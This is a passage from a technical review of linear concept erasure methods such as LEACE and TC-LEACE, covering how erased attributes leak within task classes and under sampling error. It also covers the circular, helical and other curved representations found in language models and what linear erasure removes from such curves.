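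With more than two professions, the protection can fail completely. In the earlier example of four points (±1, ±1) labelled by the sign of x₁x₂, suppose each quadrant has a different typical profession. A softmax classifier can predict the profession using the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1) the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the first profession gets a probability of 0.78 when α = 1 and more than 0.999 when α = 5. Because the predicted profession identifies the quadrant, a second linear classifier applied to that prediction can recover the label without error by giving positive weight to the first and third professions and negative weight to the others.

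The four scores are linear in the representation, so they alone would not help a linear predictor recover the concept. Picking the largest score breaks the guarantee. The paper extends the construction to any data that linear boundaries divide into regions with one concept value each. It also corrects an earlier argument that a language model's last layer cannot recover an erased concept because the layer is linear. The argument fails because that layer feeds a softmax over the whole vocabulary.

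The accompanying experiments used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT vectors of the Bias in Bios biographies. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender. To find the worst case, the researchers replaced profession with artificial labels, and trained the classifier that assigned the labels together with one that predicted gender from them. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. Because the labels were chosen adversarially and no longer predicted profession, the experiment shows what a multiclass classifier can leak. Real profession classifiers may leak much less.

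### Leakage within a task

An erased concept may become readable again once the reader knows something else about the input. Gender, for example, can become readable again among the biographies known to describe nurses. He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable whenever the task and the concept are associated and the task remains linearly readable.

Suppose hospitals share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Say that 80% of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, against 20% of those without. An ideal score for the task would average 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, regardless of tubes. But its average would then be 0.8 among patients with tubes and 0.2 among the others, which linear guardedness forbids. One way to close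 the gap is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.6:

| Average score | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.4 |
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.6 |

Patients with and without tubes now both average 0.2. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, a low score indicates a tube.

The general proof splits the covariance of the representation h with the concept z into a part within task classes and a part between them. Global guardedness makes the total zero:

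(average covariance of h and z within task classes) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀) = 0.

Here q is the share of inputs that are positive for the task. Among task positives and negatives, respectively, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares that have the concept, and m₁ and m₀ are the average representations. If task and concept are associated, ρ₁ differs from ρ₀, and if the task is still linearly readable, m₁ differs from m₀. When both hold, the second term is nonzero, so the first must be nonzero too, and a linear probe can read the concept within at least one task class.

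This conflict remains even if a stronger eraser makes the edited representation fully independent of the concept. If the task and concept are associated, a representation that keeps any information about the task must still depend on the concept within task classes. Without an association, this dependence is avoidable but can still occur. For example, suppose the task and concept are independent fair bits and the representation records only whether they are equal. The representation alone gives no information about the concept, but combined with the task label it determines the concept exactly.

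He and colleagues measured this leakage on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube. They scored attacks by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The table gives results for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. In the within-diagnosis rows, attackers know the diagnosis and have to separate patients who share it.

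| AUROC on new patients | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown to attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis, logistic attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker without the diagnosis reached only 0.804, so comparing the two would have revealed no leak. But the AUROC within diagnoses was 0.771, so the vectors still contained information about treatment history. The linear probe's score for pneumothorax fell by 0.176, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as expected from the lowered scores in the example.

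As a remedy, He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalises the concept's class means separately within each task class. It applies LEACE to a label with two coordinates, one for each task class. For members of that class, the coordinate equals z minus the class average of z, and for everyone else it is 0. TC-LEACE removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires the concept and task labels, but applying it requires neither. By design, it does not provide global guardedness, so the representation still contains whatever information the diagnosis gives about tubes.

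On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear probe's loss. Within diagnoses, the best attacker detected tubes about as well after TC-LEACE as after LEACE, and the logistic attacker did slightly better. TC-LEACE's advantage here was therefore that it kept the vectors more useful, and neither method stopped nonlinear attackers. Another defence subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes from each vector. It made tubes easier to detect, raising an MLP attacker's AUROC within diagnoses from 0.877 on unedited vectors to 0.944.

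A second test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. He et al. tested four general image models on 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling (the task) and high cheekbones (the concept). After LEACE, attackers given the task label still reached average within-task AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900. Most of the remaining concept information was nonlinear. A logistic attacker on vectors from the image model CLIP averaged 0.579, rising to 0.619 in the third of pairs whose attributes were most strongly associated, as expected from the covariance identity.

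TC-LEACE again helped linear probes for the task when the association was strong. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the loss that came from comparing images with different values of the concept. In the third with the weakest association, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. The improvement across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence for TC-LEACE comes from strongly associated labels.

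Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, also reduce the damage to the task by training a transformation that disentangles the unwanted concept from the task before applying existing erasure methods. This raised accuracy in the worst-served group by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage.

### New data

LEACE's theorem assumes the class means are known. In practice, an eraser estimates them from a sample, and estimation errors leave part of the concept behind. Suppose the true class means differ by (1, 0) but the sample means differ by (1, 0.1). Mean projection removes the component along (1, 0.1), which makes the sample means equal. On new data, the class means still differ by about 0.1 in the direction perpendicular to (1, 0.1).

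One stray coordinate matters little, but a vector with 768 coordinates has 767 directions in which such errors can accumulate. He and colleagues estimate the total for whitened representations. If the original difference is large compared with the sampling error, the squared length of the remaining difference is about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

where d is the number of dimensions, n the size of the fitting sample and p the share of inputs with the concept. The strength of the original signal drops out. With 768 dimensions and equally common classes, a sample of 10,000 leaves enough for a linear score to reach an AUROC of about 0.65 if the classes are Gaussian. A sample of 100,000 lowers this to 0.55. Real attackers should do worse, because they must estimate the leftover direction from data of their own.

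On CelebA, a linear probe trained and tested on LEACE's fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair and model. On photographs of new people, linear attackers without the task label averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model. MLP attackers reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same photographs, so sampling error accounts for only a small part of what remained readable.

Erasure is least reliable for rare combinations of labels. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax. Among new patients without a pneumothorax, a logistic attacker detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.651. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the vectors to be released, the AUROC fell to 0.502. LEACE fitted in the same way still left an AUROC of 0.564. More data would not remove this leakage, because it comes from the conflict between global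 and within-task guardedness.

An eraser can be fitted on the released vectors only when the dataset is fixed in advance. An eraser inside a deployed language model has to edit representations of new text, so its guarantee holds at best approximately, and less well if the new text differs from the fitting sample.

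## Circular and curved representations found in language models

Many researchers expected neural networks to represent concepts along straight lines, but experiments since 2024 have also found circles, helices and other curves.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in this form in 2022, and Lee and colleagues count 447 papers from 2025 that use the term. A strong version covers every feature a network uses, while a weak version covers only some. There is ample evidence for the weak version, including linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. But Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known mathematical arguments for linearity apply only to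 a model's last layer, where a linear map turns the representation into scores for the next token.

A single counterexample would refute the strong version of the hypothesis. To look for one, Engels and colleagues separated two claims within the hypothesis, that every concept lies along a single line and that an activation is the sum of a few such concepts. They reject the first and keep the second, but let concepts occupy small subspaces instead of lines.

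### Circles for days and months

Two one-dimensional features together also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that a and b are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. The second is that the feature is a mixture in which b is zero for some inputs, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. This happens, for example, when each dog breed has its own direction.

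A circle satisfies neither condition. If the first coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates depend on each other, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. The circle is also not a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points.

Real activations are too noisy for exact tests, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

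Engels and colleagues searched for candidates with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises every vector used, so the penalty is lower when many similar vectors each cover one stretch of a circle than when two vectors are used at every point. They therefore grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting point clouds.

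In GPT-2, three groups had the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on the two scores combined. Engels and colleagues had already spotted these circles by eye, and another way of combining the scores moved the months down to 105th, so the ranking supports the circles but isn't a reliable way to find them. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was active. This strength sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is more like a cone.

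To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can represent days or months on a circle and still be unable to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the token for the day. They first fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a unit circle, with day α at the angle 2πα/7. They then replaced the activation with the average over all prompts, shifted so that the map placed it at a different day's angle. This removed everything else that distinguished one prompt from another at that token. In early layers, the edit changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from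 a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying only the top five components. When they moved the activation to other points in the circle's plane, the angle largely determined Mistral's answer.

Intervening on the plane from the autoencoder also put the target answer's score above the original answer's. At layer 8 of Mistral the lead was 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to that layer. At layer 6 the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, whereas the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. These experiments show that the circle can carry the day of the week to later layers, although a model may also have a circle that it does not use in its computation.

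### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both an order and repeating digits, and language models represent both. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, represents the whole numbers from 0 to 360. The activations contained strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to whether a number is even or odd and to its last digit. The first principal component also rose roughly linearly from 0 to 99, but it jumped at 100.

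They modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The curve winds around four circles at once, one for each period, as it advances along a line, whereas an ordinary helix winds around only one. One of the nine quantities, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number a, so the fitted points span at most eight dimensions.

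Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix fit by patching activations in GPT-J. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the one the helix predicts for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The table compares the helix with the full activation, the first nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial. Each figure is the increase at the best layer.

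| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix preserved most of the information GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction, and more than the principal components did. It preserved less on three other tasks, so GPT-J's representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture. Two controls strengthen the result for addition. Deleting the helix's dimensions hurt performance about as much as deleting the entire activation, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar helices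 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B.

They propose that the models add by rotation, like adding hours on a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, and layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b. Rotation requires products of coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. If this account is right, the network already uses its curved representations to compute quantities that no linear probe can compute.

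### A character count in six dimensions

A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model represents that quantity along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. After the first layer, a linear regression predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985.

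The representation is nevertheless strongly curved. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the second-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six components were needed to capture 95% of their variance. The first three components show something like a helix, and the next three show a more complicated twist. Ten features from a sparse dictionary each respond to a range of counts along the curve. Neighboring ranges overlap, such as about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65, so usually two features are active at a time.

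Two interventions showed that the model uses this subspace. Deleting it from an early layer greatly increased prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. The second intervention used a prompt that had reached character 42 and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

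The twists may be an efficient compromise between a single dimension, which would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too much of the space. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with 150 points on a circle, each represented by a vector similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to the rest. When they squeezed these vectors into five dimensions while preserving as much of the similarity pattern as possible, the curve rippled. Vectors for moderately distant points then pointed partly away from each other, and those for points farther apart became similar again. The averages from Claude 3.5 Haiku show the same pattern.

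### Nine shapes in one model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) catalogued such shapes for Llama-3.1-8B. For most concepts, they filled a template such as "They are {age} years old" with different values, and for the rest they used existing texts. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 19, a vector with 4,096 coordinates.

| Concept | Shape | Number of inputs |
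|---|---|---|
| Colour | Paraboloid | About 900 |
| Day of the week | Circle | 420 |
| Year | Helix | 199 |
| Place | Branching tree | About 4,000 |
| Temperature | Line | 150 |
| Age | Line | 99 |
| Formality | Line | 1,000 |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 |
| Political bias | One-dimensional, continuous | Varies |

"Line" in this table probably means a range with two ends, which may still be curved. Bhalla and colleagues also describe open-ended numerical concepts such as the character count as having a linear topology, even though the character-count curve winds through six dimensions. They caution that they use the term "manifold" partly by convention and partly in the hope that it applies. The points they observe appear to lie on curved, low-dimensional structures, but whether these structures meet the strict mathematical definition remains an open question.

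The catalogue covers concepts that the researchers chose in advance. Finding manifolds automatically is harder, and Engels and colleagues did not know why their search had found so few. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders spread a manifold over many features, most of which respond to a small stretch of it. Features for different stretches need not point in similar directions, so grouping features by direction can miss the manifold. When Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features that were active together, they recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

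### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, the straight path between two of its values leaves the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what happens on this path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is four months after January?" They averaged the layer-28 activations of prompts with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities.

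They then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-neighbouring answers, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. The table gives the average distance between the steered outputs and the curve of natural outputs. It also shows how well distances between activations, measured along the first curve and in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve.

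| Concept | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight | Output distance, along curve | Output distance, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones. Bhalla and colleagues list ages as a line, but ages show the weakest correlation for straight-line distances, so the age curve must bend a great deal, at least at layer 28.

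Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found the same problem with a continuous quantity. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth, strongly curved path.

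Sarfati and colleagues shifted a prediction centred on 300 towards 700 by adding part of the difference between the average activations for the two values. Adding half of the difference should centre the prediction on 500, but by the time the centre reached 500, the predicted numbers were spread much too widely. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. The curvature was also visible in linear probes. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked on nearby pairs of values, but it was less accurate on pairs farther along the curve.

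### Ring or spokes

A curve drawn through the seven weekday averages is smooth by construction, so its smoothness is not evidence that the model uses the points between them. The evidence on whether it does is conflicting.

Engels and colleagues found some sign that the days of the week form a continuous ring rather than seven separate clusters. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday on the circle than phrases such as "very late on Monday", which lay closer to Tuesday. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues produced by steering also suggest a ring. The distinction affects the case for irreducibility because a line can pass through two of the seven clusters, so separate clusters are more like a mixture than a ring is.

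Gupta and colleagues tested continuity in several ways, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They first tested how sensitive the model is to small changes in an activation. Earlier work had found that such changes tend to have little effect downstream if the activation resembles naturally occurring ones. When Gupta and colleagues moved the layer-2 activation around the weekday circle at constant speed, the model's later activations and outputs changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. These low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like the spokes of a wheel.

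Next they tested whether times of day might occupy the gaps between weekdays, using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

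Steering confirmed that the model represents the hour outside the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the predicted hour. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates late from early, which lies outside the weekday plane, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it.

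Prompts that were ambiguous between two days did not produce activations in the gaps between spokes either. As the prompts became less definite about which day they meant, activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt was certain, but their angle from the nearest spoke was no larger.

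In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were spaced 0.90 radii apart, so the clusters overlapped. To separate out the effect of context, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text therefore mostly shifts all seven days together and hardly rotates them. The days would be much easier to tell apart with a probe that could correct for this shift.

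Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth steering in Wurgaft and colleagues' study to the intervention at layer 28, where changes pass almost directly into the output probabilities. With the same prompts, steering at layer 2 produced steps rather than a smooth change.

The sensitivity test is the weakest evidence for spokes. Part of the sevenfold pattern came from the scores of the weekday names, though a smaller version remained when those scores were excluded, and researchers do not yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. The time-of-day and web-text results are more direct, and together they make seven separate states the better description of the weekdays. This description may not apply to other curves, because weekdays take only seven values and Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour or the mean of a distribution.

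### Why a circle can count as linear

A weekday circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. It also fits what some researchers regard as the core of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that features are directions, a longer vector means a stronger feature, and features add up. Each weekday has its own direction within the plane, the length of the vector gives the strength of the feature, and the plane's contribution adds to those of other concepts. The cone that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2 fits this description.

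*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an encoding that does not fit even this looser version of the hypothesis. Gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store everything in a single vector, learned to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored a given token in the same direction at every position and used magnitude to encode the position.

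A made-up example shows how such a code works. Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B the direction (0, 1), and the three positions in a sequence have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The largest coordinate identifies the first token as A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), which identifies the second as B, and subtracting (0, 0.1) reveals the third. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. In this example, all eight sequences lie on one straight line. Along it, the second token alternates between pairs of As and pairs of Bs, so no threshold can reliably separate the two. No subspace contains the second token alone, so an eraser aimed at it would delete all three tokens.

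Csordás and colleagues tried to replace individual tokens in a network's stored vector to find out which code it used. One method searched for a separate linear subspace for each position. A second did the same for pairs of adjacent tokens, and a third added the difference between two token directions, scaled according to the position. The table gives the share of replacements that worked.

| Coordinates in the network's vector | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Scaled directions |
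|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Small networks may use magnitudes because they have too few dimensions. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many to give each a clearly separate direction in 64 dimensions. Large networks had enough dimensions and used linear subspaces. The scaled directions also worked on the large networks, probably because all the networks close their input gates in sequence, which a change of scale can imitate.

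In the networks with 64-coordinate vectors, linear and MLP probes both failed to decode the vectors, although the networks repeated 97% of sequences perfectly. Only probes that removed one token before reading the next succeeded. An MLP probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

Onion codes suit sequences that a network reads back in order. Nobody has shown that large transformers use them, but Csordás and colleagues suspect they might, because language models also represent many features in relatively few dimensions.

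### Span and spacing

For erasure, the number of dimensions a curve spans matters more than whether the curve counts as linear. A weekday circle, the number helix and the character-count curve are all intrinsically one-dimensional, but their fitted versions span two, eight and six dimensions, respectively. Removing a single direction leaves most of these dimensions intact.

The fitted dimension counts may also be too low. The 150 character-count averages could span up to 149 dimensions, and the six reported ones leave out 5% of the variance. Seven weekday averages can span six dimensions, and the circle accounts for two of them. Deleting only the plane or subspace in which a curve is visible may therefore leave part of the concept behind, and a probe could use even a small remainder if other concepts add little noise in those directions.

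A label with a finite set of categories can describe a concept completely only if the concept's values are discrete. If the weekdays are seven separate states, a label with seven categories captures everything there is to erase. Colours and the means of distributions vary continuously, so any finite set of categories leaves variation within each category. Even a linear probe may recover that variation when the class means are equal.

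## What linear erasure removes from a circle or a curve

A linear eraser applied to a circle may remove all, part or none of the information about position, depending mainly on how the label is coded. For example, the seven days of the week become indistinguishable if the label treats them as seven categories, but remain fully distinguishable if the label only marks the weekend.

The calculations below start with the simplest case, where the representation is a point on the unit circle, h = (cos θ, sin θ), and all angles θ are equally likely. The days of the week correspond to the corners of a regular heptagon, and the months to the corners of a regular dodecagon.

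### The first harmonic of the label

The two coordinates of h are uncorrelated, and each has mean zero and variance ½. Whitening therefore only rescales them, and LEACE, mean projection and SAL all apply the same orthogonal projection. The cross-covariance determines which directions they remove.

Any label that depends on the angle is a sum of harmonics:

z(θ) = a₀ + a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ + a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ + …

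Different harmonics are uncorrelated on a uniform circle, so the covariance of h = (cos θ, sin θ) with a label z is (a₁/2, b₁/2), where a₁ and b₁ are the cosine and sine coefficients of z's first harmonic. Higher harmonics of z have no effect on this covariance. If the label has several coordinates, each contributes one such column to the cross-covariance matrix, so the matrix has two rows and its rank is 0, 1 or 2. At rank 2 the eraser moves every point to the centre, and at rank 0 it changes nothing.

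At rank 1 the eraser flattens the circle onto a line. Rotate the axes so that it removes cos θ, which makes b₁ zero, and only sin θ is left. The angles θ and π − θ have the same sine, so a predictor can narrow the angle down to these two mirror images but no further. For a label that is 0 or 1, the best it can do is to average over the pair:

P(z = 1 | sin θ) = ½ [z(θ) + z(π − θ)].

Reflection reverses the sign of cos kθ when k is odd and of sin kθ when k is even, so these terms cancel in the average. Cosines with even k and sines with odd k remain, and a nonlinear probe can use them.

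Erasure is complete only if the average label is the same for every mirror pair. For a concept with two values, each pair must then contain one angle from each class, so the two classes must be equally common. Removing one direction from a uniform circle therefore cannot fully erase a two-valued concept if one value is more common than the other.

### Seven categories

If the label gives each day its own category, the class means are the seven corners of the heptagon. They do not lie on a line, so the cross-covariance has rank 2 and LEACE moves all seven days to the centre. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then recover the day from this plane, so curvature alone does not protect a concept from a linear eraser.

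Even a label that only divides the circle into thirds causes LEACE to delete the plane, because the three class means form a triangle. This also removes the position within each third, which the label did not include.

The result also holds for a cone like the one that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2. Deleting the plane of the circle leaves only the strength of the weekday feature, which reveals the day only if the model represents some days more strongly than others.

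The pair (cos θ, sin θ), which Engels and colleagues used as the target of their circular probe, is another label of rank 2. On a plain circle, erasing it removes as much as erasing seven categories does.

### Halves, quarters and shorter arcs

Suppose the circle represents the time of year and the label separates one half of the year from the other. If the first axis runs through the middle of each half, the class means are (2/π, 0) and (−2/π, 0), and LEACE removes cos θ. Each value of the remaining coordinate, sin θ, comes from one angle in each half, so it is independent of the label. Information about the label therefore falls from one bit to zero, and a nonlinear probe can do no better than a linear one. The label's higher harmonics are all odd cosines, which cancel between the two angles that share a value of sin θ.

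This result still holds with added noise if the noise has the same distribution everywhere on the circle, but it requires the angles to be equally common. If texts mentioned the middle of one half-year more often than the middle of the other, the mirror pairs would be unbalanced and a little information would remain.

The label can instead mark a quarter of the circle, such as summer, centred on θ = 0. The class means are then 0.90 and −0.30 on the first axis, and LEACE again leaves sin θ. When |sin θ| is above 0.707, the date is not in summer. When it is below 0.707, there are two equally likely dates, one in summer and one in winter. Each case covers half the points, so the uncertainty about the label given sin θ is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. Without the representation, it is 0.811 bits, so 0.311 bits of information about the label survive erasure.

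A standard accuracy test would miss this leak, because no probe can beat a constant guess of "not summer", which is right 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages a probe's accuracy on each class, does detect it. A probe that predicts summer whenever |sin θ| is below 0.707 correctly classifies all of summer and two thirds of the rest of the year, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Even the linear threshold sin θ < 0.707 reaches 0.67, because it correctly classifies all of summer and one third of the rest.

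The same argument covers any arc that takes up a share p of the circle, with p at most one half. If H(p) is the entropy of the label, the information left is

H(p) − 2p bits.

The information that survives erasure is largest, at 0.322 bits, when the arc covers a fifth of the circle, but as a share of the original information it grows as the arc shrinks. For an arc of one month, 0.247 of 0.414 bits survive, or 60%. The best balanced accuracy is then 95%, while the best plain accuracy stays at the base rate of 92%. For every arc that covers a fraction p of less than half the circle, the best plain accuracy remains 1 − p, so it is the wrong measure for checking whether an eraser has removed a rare value of a cyclic concept.

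### The weekend, with and without noise

On the heptagon, put Saturday and Sunday at −π/7 and π/7, on either side of the first axis. The label "weekend" has its first harmonic along this axis, so LEACE removes cos θ. The days keep these values of sin θ:

| Day | Value left |
|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | −0.434, 0.434 |
| Friday, Monday | −0.975, 0.975 |
| Thursday, Tuesday | −0.782, 0.782 |
| Wednesday | 0 |

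Weekend days are the only ones with |sin θ| = 0.434, so a nonlinear probe can still read the label perfectly. It can also identify each day, because all seven values of sin θ differ. Erasing "weekend" therefore destroys no information, whereas erasing an arc of the same length on a continuous circle would destroy about two thirds of it.

The probe has to be flexible enough to separate the weekend from the weekdays. A quadratic function of sin θ can pick out one interval, and any interval that contains Saturday and Sunday also contains Wednesday. The best quadratic probe therefore classifies six of the seven days correctly, while a constant guess gets five. A fourth-degree polynomial classifies all seven correctly.

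Noise weakens this result because the values lie close together. The working days with values nearest to Sunday's 0.434 are Tuesday (0.782) and Wednesday (0). Two equal bell curves merge into a single peak once their standard deviation exceeds half the distance between their centers. For Sunday and Tuesday, that threshold is 0.17.

Gupta and colleagues' measurements in Llama-3.1-8B give a realistic range for the scatter, from 0.65 times the circle's radius in web text to 0.23 times after correcting for the shift due to context. If the scatter is Gaussian and equal in both directions of the plane, the noise in each coordinate is 0.46 or 0.16 times the radius. The table shows the best possible results on a regular heptagon with this noise.

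| Noise per coordinate | Balanced accuracy before erasure, linear probe | Balanced accuracy after erasure, any probe | Plain accuracy after erasure, any probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 86% |
| 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 71% |

With the scatter of ordinary web text, accuracy falls to the base rate of 71%, and balanced accuracy is only moderately above chance (0.5). A probe limited to this one coordinate would recover little of the label, but a probe that could estimate the context's shift from the rest of the activation would be subject only to the smaller noise and would still recover most of it.

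### Labels that leave the circle untouched

Label each date by whether it is closer to a solstice or to an equinox. The solstice class consists of two opposite quarters of the circle, and the equinox class of the other two. Both class means are at the centre, so the representation is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. With the solstices at θ = 0 and θ = π, the quadratic expression

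x² − y² = cos²θ − sin²θ = cos 2θ

is positive for solstice dates and negative for equinox dates, so a quadratic probe reads the label without error.

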